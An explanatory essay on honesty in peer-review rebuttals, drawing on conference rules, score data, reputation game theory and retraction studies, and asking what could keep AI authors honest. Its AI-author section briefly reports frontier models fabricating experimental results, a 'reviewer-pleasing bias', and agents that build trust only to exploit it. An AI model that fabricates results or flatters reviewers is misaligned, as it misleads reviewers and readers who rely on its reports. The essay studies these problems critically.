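# What keeps human authors honest in peer-review rebuttals, and what could do the same for AI authors

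## Rebuttals and the claims a reviewer cannot check

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a conference or journal publishes it. The organisers or editors send a paper to several people in the same field, often without telling them who wrote it. These reviewers write reports on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, usually with questions and sometimes with a score. In many fields, the author can then reply in writing to the reviewers' criticisms before the decision on the paper. This reply is called a rebuttal.

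Reviewers sometimes know the field better than the author does, but the author knows what happened in the project, including which experiments ran, which ones failed, and whether anybody checked the long proof a second time. Reviewers see only what the author chooses to write down, so part of what keeps a rebuttal honest has to come from outside it. Human authors have their careers, reputations and colleagues to think of. AI systems now also write proofs and papers that experts review, and it is an open question whether anything comparable could keep the systems' replies honest.

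### From the reviews to the final version

Rebuttals are unusually easy to study in machine learning because its big conferences run their reviewing on a website called OpenReview and later publish much of it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes nearly all of it. For its 2027 conference, ICLR set 5 November 2026 for the release of reviews and gave authors and reviewers until 18 November to discuss them in public. During this discussion, authors post replies as comments and may also upload a revised paper. Under ICLR's author guidelines, software marks changes from the original submission, and reviewers may ignore revisions that depart too far from it. After the public discussion, reviewers confer in private with the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, and authors learn the decision on 16 December. If a paper is accepted, its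 authors submit the final text, called the camera-ready version, some weeks after the decision.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives authors less room. Its 2026 author instructions allowed no revised paper during the response period. Its reviewer instructions limited the discussion to a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a follow-up from the author, each of at most 5,000 characters. The reviewer then wrote a final justification saying whether the rebuttal had resolved the main concerns. After acceptance, authors "may choose to (but are not required to)" make the changes that reviewers suggested. The organisers publish the original submission and the rebuttal beside the final paper "to improve accountability". Anyone can compare them, but the instructions don't assign anyone to do so.

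A journal can hold authors to their promised revisions more firmly than a conference can. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) lets authors revise during the discussion. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an editor can also accept a paper on condition that the authors make particular revisions, and the journal publishes it only after the editor has verified them in the camera-ready version. A conference accepts the paper before the authors make the promised changes, and they may never make them. Some journals also publish the reviewers' reports and the authors' responses. According to *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025), an announcement by Springer Nature, *Nature* does this for every accepted research paper submitted since 16 June 2025.

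Conference reviewers have little time for checking. ICML asked for reviewers with the research experience of a second-year graduate student and aimed to give each one five or six papers. On its five-point confidence scale, the three lowest levels all include the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked." The highest of those three is "fairly confident", so a reviewer can be fairly confident in a verdict without having carefully checked the proofs. ICLR does not require its reviewers to read a paper's appendix or look at its code, though it encourages them to look at the code.

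### What a raised score is worth

An author with lukewarm reviews can gain a lot from a persuasive rebuttal. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers before and after the rebuttals. OpenReview displays only the latest scores, so the researchers saved the initial ones as soon as the reviews came out.

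| Change in a paper's average score | Accepted, 2024 | Accepted, 2025 | Average before rebuttal, 2024 | Average before rebuttal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 57.6% | 55.7% | 5.31 | 5.21 |
| Unchanged | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.51 | 4.30 |
| Fell | 6.4% | 8.0% | 4.91 | 4.88 |

Their counts imply that papers with a raised average made up about 78% of the accepted papers in 2024 and about 88% in 2025. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for an earlier ICLR, which accepted 58% of the papers whose scores rose and 13% of those whose scores stayed the same. There are no comparable figures for 2026 because ICLR (2026) reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and froze the discussion after someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers.

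These figures are associations, and Kargaran and colleagues warn against reading them as causes. Papers whose scores rose had started most of a point higher than papers whose scores did not change, close to the line between rejection and acceptance. In 2025 authors joined the discussion for 96% of the reviews whose scores rose but only 66% of those whose scores did not move, so the "unchanged" row probably includes a fair number of papers whose authors had given up. Reviewers' scores also tend to converge. A reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores predicted changes better than any strategy in the rebuttal. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) has a similar result for the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where the gap between a reviewer and the other reviewers explained more than how convincing, specific or polite the author's response was.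 Those qualities still had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers.

Kargaran and colleagues also estimate that rebuttals influence roughly one in five top papers. They ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttals and looked at the top 30%, about the share that ICLR accepts. Nearly 20% of the papers in that group before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards. Rank is only a proxy for acceptance, because area chairs consider more than the average score, and the estimate counts every score change in the period, whatever caused it. The effect can be smaller at other conferences. For ACL 2018, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an analysis in which 13% of scores changed but the changes probably affected acceptance for only 6.6% of papers.

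Believing that a good answer helps is enough to tempt an author, and an author with a borderline paper has reason to believe it. Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in a sample of rebuttals, then fitted a regression to see which ones went with raised scores. Clarifications backed by evidence had a positive weight (0.23), vague defences had a negative one (−0.29), and promises of future changes had a weak link (0.09, with a spread between runs almost as large as the weight itself). The labels do not record whether the cited evidence existed. An author who never ran the experiment can write the same sentence as one who did, and a reviewer who cannot tell the two apart may reward both.

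### Three kinds of statement

Suppose a paper offers a new method for forecasting floods from rainfall records, with a theorem about the method's error and a table in which it beats the standard method. A reviewer objects that the proof divides by a quantity that might be zero and that the code is missing. The reviewer adds that the gain in the table might be luck, because training starts from random numbers and the author seems to have trained the model only once.

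The author replies that the quantity is one plus a square and so can never be zero. The reviewer can check this at once, with the page open and a minute to spare. A false answer would probably not survive the discussion, so honesty here needs no help from the author's career. (Plenty of steps in real proofs are harder than this. If the reply had leaned on forty pages of unpublished algebra, the reviewer could not have settled the matter in a fortnight.)

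To the second objection the author replies: "We have since trained the model from ten random starts, and it beat the standard method every time." Suppose the author actually trained it from only four, and it failed to beat the standard method in two of them. To discover this during the review, the reviewer would need the code, the rainfall data, computer time and several days of work, to check one sentence in one of the five or six papers they have to review. ICLR would let the author upload a table of the ten runs, but the author could easily make up the numbers. If another group repeats the experiment two years later and fails, the author can always point to some difference in the set-up.

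A rebuttal may also contain commitments, which are explicit statements that the author will add, change or release something, such as "We will add the ten runs to the camera-ready version and release our code." When the author makes a commitment, there is nothing yet to check. The author may be sincere and still forget it months later. It is often easy to find out by looking at the final paper, but by then the paper has already been accepted. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research* that authors can promise revisions in rebuttals and never make them.

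How checkable a statement is depends partly on the conference's rules. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts passages from ICLR 2024 rebuttals by what the author did about the criticism: made a concrete revision, gave a specific plan, made a vague commitment, defended the paper without changing it, or deflected. "We have rewritten Section 3" counts as a concrete revision. At ICLR a reviewer can open the new file and check, but at ICML in 2026 reviewers could not see the revised file, so the same sentence was closer to a promise. Vague commitments are a separate problem, because an author who promises to "clarify the discussion" has promised so little that nobody could later show the promise was broken.

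Safeguards from outside the exchange therefore matter for the ten runs and for the promised code. They have little to add on the square.

### When the author is an AI system

An AI author is an AI system that produces a research claim or proof and answers reviewers' objections to it, whoever is named on the paper. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and releases its work. If an AI author had written the flood paper, the reviewer would read the same sentence about ten random starts and find it just as hard to check.

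Checking AI work has been hard even in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to carry all its evidence on the page. In the first round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems, the systems together solved at least six of ten problems, but the organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", as Harvard FAS reported. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, published in March 2026, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the difficulty of checking, and the mathematician Daniel Litt said, "The models are not very honest." For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, used a review process much closer to a journal's. Mathematicians refereed the AI solutions blind and, according to Harvard CMSA's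 *First Proof, Second Batch*, rated each one as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

Models have improved a great deal since that spring, and the checking problem now arises in harder mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers eleven preprints that OpenAI released, each reporting progress on a central problem. OSVerify, an automated refereeing system, found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. A second case from the same work is closer to a rebuttal. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the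 proof. Neither case suggests deceit, but knowing that an error would be an honest mistake doesn't help a reviewer who cannot check the step.

If an AI author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so a reviewer can settle at once whether the proof is valid. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Without a formal version, the amount an AI can write makes reviewing harder. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for working mathematicians, reports that such a system can generate a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. It also lists a "reviewer-pleasing bias" among the difficulties of repeated review and revision.

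No tool can check experimental results the way Lean checks proofs. Kong and colleagues surveyed AI research systems through June 2026 and conclude that even frontier models still fabricate results under scientific pressure, and that AI remains fragile at research-level experiments. If a model fabricated results to answer the reviewer's question about luck, it would report ten runs that never took place.

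Four things might keep a human author honest in the sentence about the ten runs. The first is the author's career, since jobs and grants go to people whom others trust. The second is the harm the author would suffer from a retraction, the public withdrawal of a published paper. The third is that the author can be identified, because ICLR attaches names to every submission after decisions, including the rejected ones. The fourth is that the author has to remain in a research community with people who will later be reviewers, co-authors or employers. An AI author may well have none of these, though its operator may have some.

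Three counterparts might help keep an AI author honest. The operator or the conference could log the AI's commitments, so that someone can check the final version against them and see whether the promised code appeared. Someone could also run later audits, which check the AI's statements against better evidence than the reviewer had at the time. For the flood paper, that evidence would be the computer's record of how many times the model trained. Finally, the developer could apply training penalties, which lower the AI's score in training when an audit finds that it made a false statement. Logs and audits only uncover what happened, while penalties are meant to change what the AI writes next time. The penalties can be no more accurate than the audits they are based on.

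## How future dealings can make honesty pay

Game theorists have studied exchanges like the rebuttal since the early 1980s, usually with an adviser, a manager or a trader in the author's place. Most of their models leave out conscience, so they do little to explain why plenty of authors would report the ten random starts truthfully even if nobody could ever find out. The models assume an author who would lie whenever it benefited them, and help to work out when it would.

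### One exchange between strangers

Suppose an author and a reviewer deal with each other only once, and the reviewer cannot check anything the author writes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of situation. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. A false message is as easy to send as a true one, so economists call such messages cheap talk. The paper looks for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing course alone.

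The sender in their model wants nearly the same decision as the receiver. As a peer-review example, suppose a paper's true quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The reviewer wants to give the score the paper deserves, and the author wants one point more. The reviewer cannot take the author's word for the quality, because every author would then add a point. The author can credibly convey only whether the quality is above or below 3. The reviewer then gives the middle of the range, which is 1.5 for the low message and 6.5 for the high one. An author whose paper deserves exactly 3 would like a 4, which is 2.5 points from both scores, and so has no preference between the messages. An author does best with the high message if the paper is better than that and with the low one if it is worse, so nobody gains by lying.

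If the author wanted only a tenth of a point extra, the messages could sort papers into as many as seven ranges. If the author wanted two and a half points extra, the reviewer could learn nothing. Sobel and Crawford prove the general pattern, that messages can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things. (The original proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

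Real authors are usually in a worse position than this, because they want acceptance whatever the paper deserves. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when every sender wants the same response. If job applicants could raise their wages just by describing themselves as able, they would all do it, and employers would pay them all the same. Likewise, every author would report ten good runs, whatever the runs had shown, so a reviewer should ignore the report. Yet the ICLR data showed that reviewers tend to raise their scores after clarifications that cite evidence. Either they are too trusting or they believe something outside the exchange restrains authors.

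Authors can credibly communicate a little more in special cases. An author with two results may be able to say credibly which is stronger, even if the reviewer would not believe that either is strong, because praising one means admitting that the other is weaker. Proof helps much more. Sobel describes senders who can document their claims and cannot forge the documents. The author with the best results shows them. The author with the next best results then does the same, to avoid being grouped with everyone below, and so on until reviewers treat silence as an admission of poor results. This works only if authors and reviewers agree on what counts as better, and if the documents are hard to fake, unlike a table of ten runs.

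### The honesty condition

Now suppose that the author submits a paper every year and that people who learn of a lie will stop trusting its author. Four quantities matter:

- *g* is what the author gains at once from the lie.
- *q* is the detection probability, the chance that someone later finds the lie out and traces it to the author.
- *v* is what the author loses in every later year if that happens. It is the difference between a trusted author's year and a distrusted author's year, so it is usually less than the author's whole income or standing.
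- δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of a benefit one year away. It is lower for impatient authors and for authors who may soon leave research.

A loss of *v* next year counts as δ*v* today, the same loss a year later as δ²*v*, and so on. Call the total *L*. Multiplying every term by δ gives the same series without its first term, so *L* − δ*L* = δ*v*, and therefore *L* = δ*v*/(1 − δ). This is the author's continuation value, or what the author expects to gain in future from other people's trust. The lie puts it at risk with probability *q*, so honesty pays if

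*g* ≤ *q* · δ*v*/(1 − δ).

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the textbook version, in which detection is certain, so *q* drops out. Suppose a lie is worth 10 and trust is worth 2 a year.

| δ | Continuation value | Lowest detection probability at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no future) | 0 | None is high enough |
| 0.8 | 8 | None is high enough |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.56 |
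| 0.95 | 38 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 0.05 |

Small differences in δ greatly change the detection probability needed to keep an author honest. An author with δ = 0.95 needs less than half the probability that an author with δ = 0.9 does, and an author with δ = 0.8 would lie even if detection were certain.

The table assumes that the loss starts the year after the lie. If it starts two years later than that, because another group is slow to repeat the flood experiment, the continuation value at stake for an author at 0.9 falls from 18 to about 14.6, and the required detection probability rises to 0.69. With a delay of six years, even certain detection would not be enough to deter the lie.

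Honest authors sometimes lose trust too, for example when another group uses slightly different rainfall data and fails to reproduce a sound result. The threat of losing trust therefore deters lying only to the extent that lying makes the loss more likely. If liars lose trust 60% of the time and honest authors 10% of the time, lying adds 50 percentage points to the risk. For the author at 0.9, that added risk amounts to an expected loss of 9, which is less than the author gains by lying.

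The condition also doesn't guarantee honesty where it holds, because it assumes that people will stop trusting a liar and that authors expect them to. In a field where everybody keeps trusting authors who fabricate runs, *v* is zero and lying is an equilibrium too.

### Saving up trust for one large lie

The gain from lying varies from one rebuttal to the next. An author with δ = 0.95 and a detection probability of 0.3 has an expected loss of 11.4 from lying, so the author will not tell a lie that gains 10 but will tell one that gains 15. The author may even be honest about small things deliberately, so that people will believe the large lie.

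Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this problem as one person deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through conduct. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This gives even someone with bad motives a reason to be accurate for a while, and Sobel works out when such a person gains more by exploiting the trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) report that in this and later models, people usually build trust first and then exploit it, which destroys it.

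So an author's clean record on small matters may be poor evidence about a claim on which a career depends. A stronger reputation does not necessarily make an author more honest, either. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model AI agents that sell services online, where a better and longer record brings in more business. An agent with a good record has more to lose from cheating, but it also handles more of other people's money and can take more in one go. The equivalent in a rebuttal is that reviewers no longer ask a trusted author for the code. *Tempting the Agent*, as the paper is called, is mainly about agents that can start again under a new name, but it also considers making each agent put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. The deposit makes cheating less attractive but honest business more expensive.

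### Careers and settled reputations

The value of trust also changes over a career. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) examines the economist Eugene Fama's argument that managers will work hard without bonuses because they care about their reputation in the labour market. In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and they pay each year's wage in advance, based on what they expect. Extra effort this year raises output, which makes the manager look more able and raises later wages. Employers know this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled. Managers still make the effort, because one who stopped would look less able than the rest.

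The incentive is normally strongest early in a career and weakens as employers learn about the manager's ability. Suppose that what they know at the start is worth as much as one year's results. The first year's output then gets a weight of one half in their new estimate, the second year's gets a third, and the tenth year's only one eleventh. Once they know the manager's ability almost exactly, another good year barely changes their estimate, and this reason for effort almost disappears. Holmstrom finds that the incentive lasts if ability keeps changing, because employers then always have something new to learn. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics, but the results are qualitatively the same.

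If the same holds for authors, a famous researcher has less reason than a newcomer to take care over any one rebuttal, because one weak paper will hardly change anyone's opinion. But the comparison is imperfect, because Holmstrom's managers can impress employers only by working, while an author can also impress reviewers by making up experimental runs. Proof of fabrication would also change people's opinion of a famous researcher much more than another disappointing result would.

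A model in Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), *The Career Effects of Scandal*, can be used to quantify this difference. In it, the scientific community judges whether a scientist is reliable by watching for retractions, which unreliable scientists have α times as often as reliable ones. A retraction lowers the community's estimate of the probability that a scientist is reliable from *p* to *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)α). If the estimate starts at 90%, a retraction lowers it to 69% when α is 4, and to 8% when α is 100, as it might be for outright fraud. An established author's reputation can therefore survive a few honest mistakes, but would suffer badly if a lie were exposed.

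### Strangers who share a record

An author who deceives a reviewer may never meet that reviewer again, so other people have to do most of the punishing. With anonymous review, neither may know who the other is. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) lists journal refereeing as a case where people don't know whom they are dealing with.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to them personally. As Pei explains, everyone starts out cooperating, and anyone who meets a cheat cheats from then on. The cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. If that person is patient enough, the loss outweighs the original gain. In peer review, this would mean that a researcher whom one author had deceived would begin to deceive everyone else.

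It is hard to imagine a research field working this way, and Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Kandori's own caveats that the strategy punishes innocent people and that a little noise makes cooperation break down completely. Pei points out that somebody who has just met the first cheat may prefer to go on cooperating, to slow the spread, so the threat of punishment may not be credible. The economist Glenn Ellison solved this with occasional amnesties, which make people more willing to punish by making the punishment milder. But Wolitzky describes later results in which cooperation still fails in a large community if a small fixed share of members always cheats. It can fail even when members recognise one another, as long as any two of them rarely meet. Gossip can restore cooperation by letting people learn about others they have never dealt with.

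Kandori's other main result fits research better. If every member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. An author's name, with the publications and retractions attached to it, works as such a label.

Wolitzky's survey also covers how much a label has to contain. If it lists only a person's own actions, nobody can tell whether they cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheat. Adding what the partner did solves this problem. But a simpler label is enough if people punish by refusing to deal with cheats, since nobody is tempted to refuse a partner they expect to be honest. Much punishment in research takes this form, as when departments don't hire an author or colleagues find other co-authors. A list of an author's confirmed false statements might therefore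 be enough.

Someone still has to report misconduct before it can go on the list. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay sales in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings soon after buyers did, particularly when both ratings were negative, which looked like retaliation. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers receive ratings. A junior researcher who suspects a senior one of inventing runs has the same reason to keep quiet, because the senior researcher may later review the junior one's papers.

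### The retiring author

An author who will retire after the current paper will write no more rebuttals, so the continuation value of being believed is zero. Any lie that gains the author something is then worth telling, even if it is certain to be discovered. A doctoral student who has already accepted a job outside research may be in much the same position.

Authors with only a few years left in research are also hard to deter. With *n* years to go, the continuation value is δ*v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). Given the earlier gain of 10 and yearly loss of 2, an author with δ = 0.95 must have at least six years left for honesty to be the better choice, even if detection is certain. If the detection probability is one half, the author must have at least fifteen.

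These figures are generous because they are based on the assumption that reviewers will trust the author through the last paper. If reviewers know which paper is the last, they will not believe its rebuttal. The author then has no future trust to protect in the rebuttal before it, so reviewers should not believe that one either. Rasmusen (1989) shows that in any repeated game with a fixed number of rounds, this reasoning extends back to the first round, so cooperation never starts.

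People don't usually behave like this, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) offers an explanation. It reconsiders a game in which a chain store faces a fixed number of competitors one after another. By the backward argument, the store would gain nothing from a reputation for toughness. But if the competitors are even slightly unsure what the store wants, a reputation is worth having in all but perhaps the last few encounters. In peer review, reviewers would be unsure whether an author is honest by nature. If they believe that some authors are, the others gain by acting honestly until near the end of their dealings with reviewers, so a few naturally honest authors can improve how the rest behave.

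It also helps if players don't know when the game will end, which is why δ can include the chance of leaving. A theorem by Fudenberg and Levine guarantees a player with a reputation nearly as much as they could get by making a binding promise in advance. But according to *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), this guarantee depends crucially on the player being very patient and expecting a great many more rounds, so it may not apply to the many authors who publish only a few papers.

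### Discipline and information

So far, reputation has mattered because it gives the author a reason to behave. It can also inform other people, even when it doesn't influence the author. Azoulay and colleagues' model includes only this second effect. The community learns how reliable a scientist is, but the scientist makes no choices. In the same way, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still useful to anyone who knows to subtract two degrees.

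As a person's record becomes more informative, it can give them less incentive. Holmstrom's young managers have the strongest incentive to work hard because employers know so little about them. By the time their record is long enough to tell employers much, that incentive is a good deal weaker.

An AI author's track record could help reviewers even if it had no effect on how truthful the AI is. Suppose auditors check 200 of its statements about experiments and find that 10 are false. A reviewer who reads another such statement could start from a one-in-twenty chance that it is false, provided the operator has not changed the system and the new statement resembles the ones the auditors checked. This would help reviewers decide how far to believe the AI and which claims to check first.

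An author's record is informative only if honest and dishonest authors would have produced different ones. Suppose a reviewer thinks that half of all authors are opportunists, who tell the truth about small matters 80% of the time, and the rest always tell the truth. After five true statements about small matters, the reviewer should be about 75% confident that the author is honest. But if opportunists always tell the truth about small matters to build trust they can exploit later, the reviewer should stay at 50% however long the record gets. An AI author that does not plan around its record would not build trust this way, so its record might be better evidence than a human's. It could still be accurate on small claims and unreliable on large ones for other reasons.

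The contents of the record also matter. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) deals with people who want to be known for acting in the right circumstances. A reviewer likewise wants to know whether an author reports success only when the experiment succeeded. The reviewer cannot learn this from old rebuttals unless someone has checked the statements in them against what happened.

### What the human argument needs

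Fear of losing trust can keep an author honest only if all of the following hold:

- The author has a future that matters. A long career is not enough if the author would do about as well without anybody's trust.
- Someone is likely to detect the lie, and soon enough for the loss to weigh with the author.
- People can attribute it to the right person. Wolitzky explains why punishing a whole group works badly when the group is large. One member's conduct hardly affects whether the group suffers, so each has little reason to behave.
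- The community has a shared memory, so that the people who deal with the author next know what happened.
- The author cares about the cost. If reviewers stop believing an AI author, its operator may lose money or standing, but that restrains the AI only if the loss somehow affects what it writes.

An author loses nothing unless detection, attribution and shared memory all succeed, so modest failure rates compound. If each works four times out of five, an author loses trust after only 51% of lies. With a gain of 10, a yearly loss of 2 and δ = 0.9, honesty pays only if that share is at least 56%.

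## What a retraction costs an author

To apply the honesty condition to real authors, we need to know how much they lose when people stop trusting them and how likely that is. Retractions offer the best measurements of both because they are public, dated, and linked to named authors.

A retracted paper normally stays online, with a notice telling readers not to rely on it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) distinguishes retraction from withdrawal, which an author requests before publication, from correction, which fixes minor errors, and from removal, where the publisher takes the paper down. Journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as fraud. In one case, the authors realised they had analysed a butterfly's genes instead of a dragonfly's. Readers often can't tell whether a retraction was for fraud or a mistake. The engineering society IEEE has retracted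 10,094 papers, and 9,526 of the notices give little or no information about the reason.

### The fall in citations

Researchers credit each other's work by citing it, so a fall in citations to an author's other papers is a sign of lost trust. Azoulay and colleagues compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published next to the retracted papers in the same journal issues. They counted only citations to papers published before the retraction, since a retraction cannot change the quality of those papers. They also left out papers in the same narrow subfield as the retracted one, because readers may turn away from a whole line of research after a retraction, including work by people who did nothing wrong.

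Citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group. The drop was 17.6% after retractions for misconduct and 8.2% after retractions for honest mistakes. It grew over the years and appears to be permanent.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) covered every field in the Web of Science, a large citation database. The study started with 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retraction. It compared 45,039 earlier papers by the same people with papers from the same field and year that had the same pattern of citations before the retraction. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, each earlier paper received 6.9% fewer citations a year on average, and 12.5% fewer from the fifth year on. The average loss was less than a tenth of a citation a year per paper, but the average author had about 26 earlier papers, which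 together lost about 2.4 citations a year, close to the 2.9 lost by the retracted paper itself. Authors who had reported the error themselves suffered no significant loss.

An author can lose a job and funding as well as citations. Azoulay and colleagues describe Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher whom the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) censured for serious misconduct in 1987. Glueck had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH funding again, but he found a post at a hospital and was still an active researcher in 2014.

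### How far belief should fall

Azoulay and colleagues explain these losses with the model of belief described earlier, in which a retraction makes readers revise *p*, the probability that a scientist is reliable. If λG is the rate of retractions among reliable scientists and λB the rate among unreliable ones (so that λB/λG is the earlier α), the new probability is

*p*′ = *p*λG / (*p*λG + (1 − *p*)λB).

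Suppose *p* is 0.8, so readers would expect 80 out of 100 such scientists to be reliable. If unreliable scientists have retractions four times as often as reliable ones, the 20 unreliable scientists will have 80 retractions for every 80 that the reliable scientists have. Half of all retractions then belong to reliable scientists, and the probability falls to 0.5. If unreliable scientists have retractions sixteen times as often, they will have 320 for every 80 that the reliable scientists have, and the probability falls to 0.2.

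| Probability before the retraction | After, if λB is 4 times λG | After, if 16 times | After, if 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The citation data roughly match the model's prediction that well-trusted scientists lose little from an honest mistake and a great deal from proven fraud. Eminent scientists lost more citations than others after misconduct but not after mistakes, though splitting the sample four ways makes this comparison statistically uncertain.

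Misconduct accounts for about the same share of retractions among eminent scientists as among everyone else. If misconduct is a much stronger sign of unreliability than a mistake is, that share should be smaller for eminent scientists, who have fewer retractions overall. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that readers may overrate what misconduct reveals, or hear more about it when the culprit is famous. Readers may also be punishing the author by citing the work less.

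### Who in the team pays

Most papers have several authors, and outsiders rarely know which of them was at fault. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) looked at how the blame is divided among coauthors. The title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that famous members of a team get most of the credit for its successes. They studied 732 authors on 276 retracted team-written papers. None of the authors had another retraction, and none of the teams had reported its own error.

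After a retraction, an author of average standing lost about 10.8% of the yearly citations to earlier work, while eminent authors lost little or nothing. Less eminent authors lost the most when they had an eminent co-author. Their citations fell about 15% further than those of an eminent author in the same kind of team. They lost less if the team included beginners, who presumably attracted some of the suspicion. The beginners had no earlier papers, so their own losses can't be measured this way.

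This result and the finding that misconduct hurts eminent scientists most come from different comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared senior scientists on different papers and excluded students and postdoctoral researchers. Jin and colleagues compared people on the same paper in cases where it was unclear who had done wrong. They also found that eminence gave no protection to authors with several retractions, where there is much less doubt about who was responsible. So if a student and a well-known professor sign the rebuttal about the ten random starts, and someone later shows that the runs never took place, the student is likely to lose more, whichever of them wrote the sentence.

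*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports that first authors lost reputation after a retraction, and lost more if they had fabricated or falsified data, but that their institutions did not appear to lose any. If readers treated an AI author's operator as they treat a university, retractions would give the operator little reason to prevent false statements. But readers may find it easier to blame a company that sells the system that wrote the paper.

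### Leaving research

*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) covers 14,579 authors who had a paper retracted between 1990 and 2015. Its best-known figure is that, of the about 5,200 who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. The paper's discussion section misstates this as a percentage of all authors with a retraction. The 2,400 who left in that period were 16.5% of the 14,579. Another 1,837 had left at least two years before the retraction, and the remaining 10,342, or 71%, either left later or were still publishing in 2020.

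Even 16.5% would be too high an estimate of the share who left because of a retraction. The 2,400 who left had on average published for two and a half years and written about five papers, while those who stayed had published for more than thirteen years and written 69. Many doctoral students write a few papers and then take a job elsewhere without ever having a retraction. To allow for this, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with similar people who had no retraction, and found that those with retractions left earlier. A regression on the full sample also finds that authors were much more likely to leave after a retraction than before it. But it probably exaggerates the effect, because it includes the years before the retracted paper came out, when the authors could hardly have quit, since they went on to write that paper.

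Publicity seems to matter. The gap between the matched authors widened as the retraction received more attention online, but 64% of the retracted papers never received any.

In the five years after a retraction, the authors who stayed kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than similar authors without a retraction. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive, but the new ones had more citations. Even when the retraction was for misconduct, the new collaborators were more productive and more cited than those of the comparison group. The data show no sign of the general boycott we would expect if researchers punished cheats by refusing to work with them. However, some of the authors will have been innocent co-authors whom colleagues wanted to support, and the study leaves out anyone with several retractions.

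Retractions are not rare even among highly cited scientists. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) found at least one retraction for 3.3% of the roughly 217,000 scientists with the greatest career-long citation impact, and for 13.8% of the top thousand. Very productive scientists have more papers that could be retracted, which may explain much of the difference.

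### From punishment to prevention

All of these studies start from a retraction, so they don't include authors who considered inventing ten runs and decided against it. Azoulay and colleagues left authors' choices out of their model because they lacked the data to include them. The studies measure how much the community punishes authors, not how much misconduct that punishment prevents. They also don't measure what undetected liars gain. But Azoulay and colleagues point to earlier evidence that retracted papers had attracted unusually many citations before the retraction, so a false result may benefit its author considerably until it is retracted.

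A Dutch survey comes closer to measuring prevention. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) asked 6,813 researchers about their conduct over the previous three years, and how likely they thought reviewers and collaborators were to detect bad practice. Researchers who thought reviewers were more likely to detect it were less likely to admit fabricating or falsifying research. The odds were 38% lower for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought detection by reviewers was. How likely they thought detection by collaborators was made no difference, which is odd, because collaborators are usually much closer to the data.

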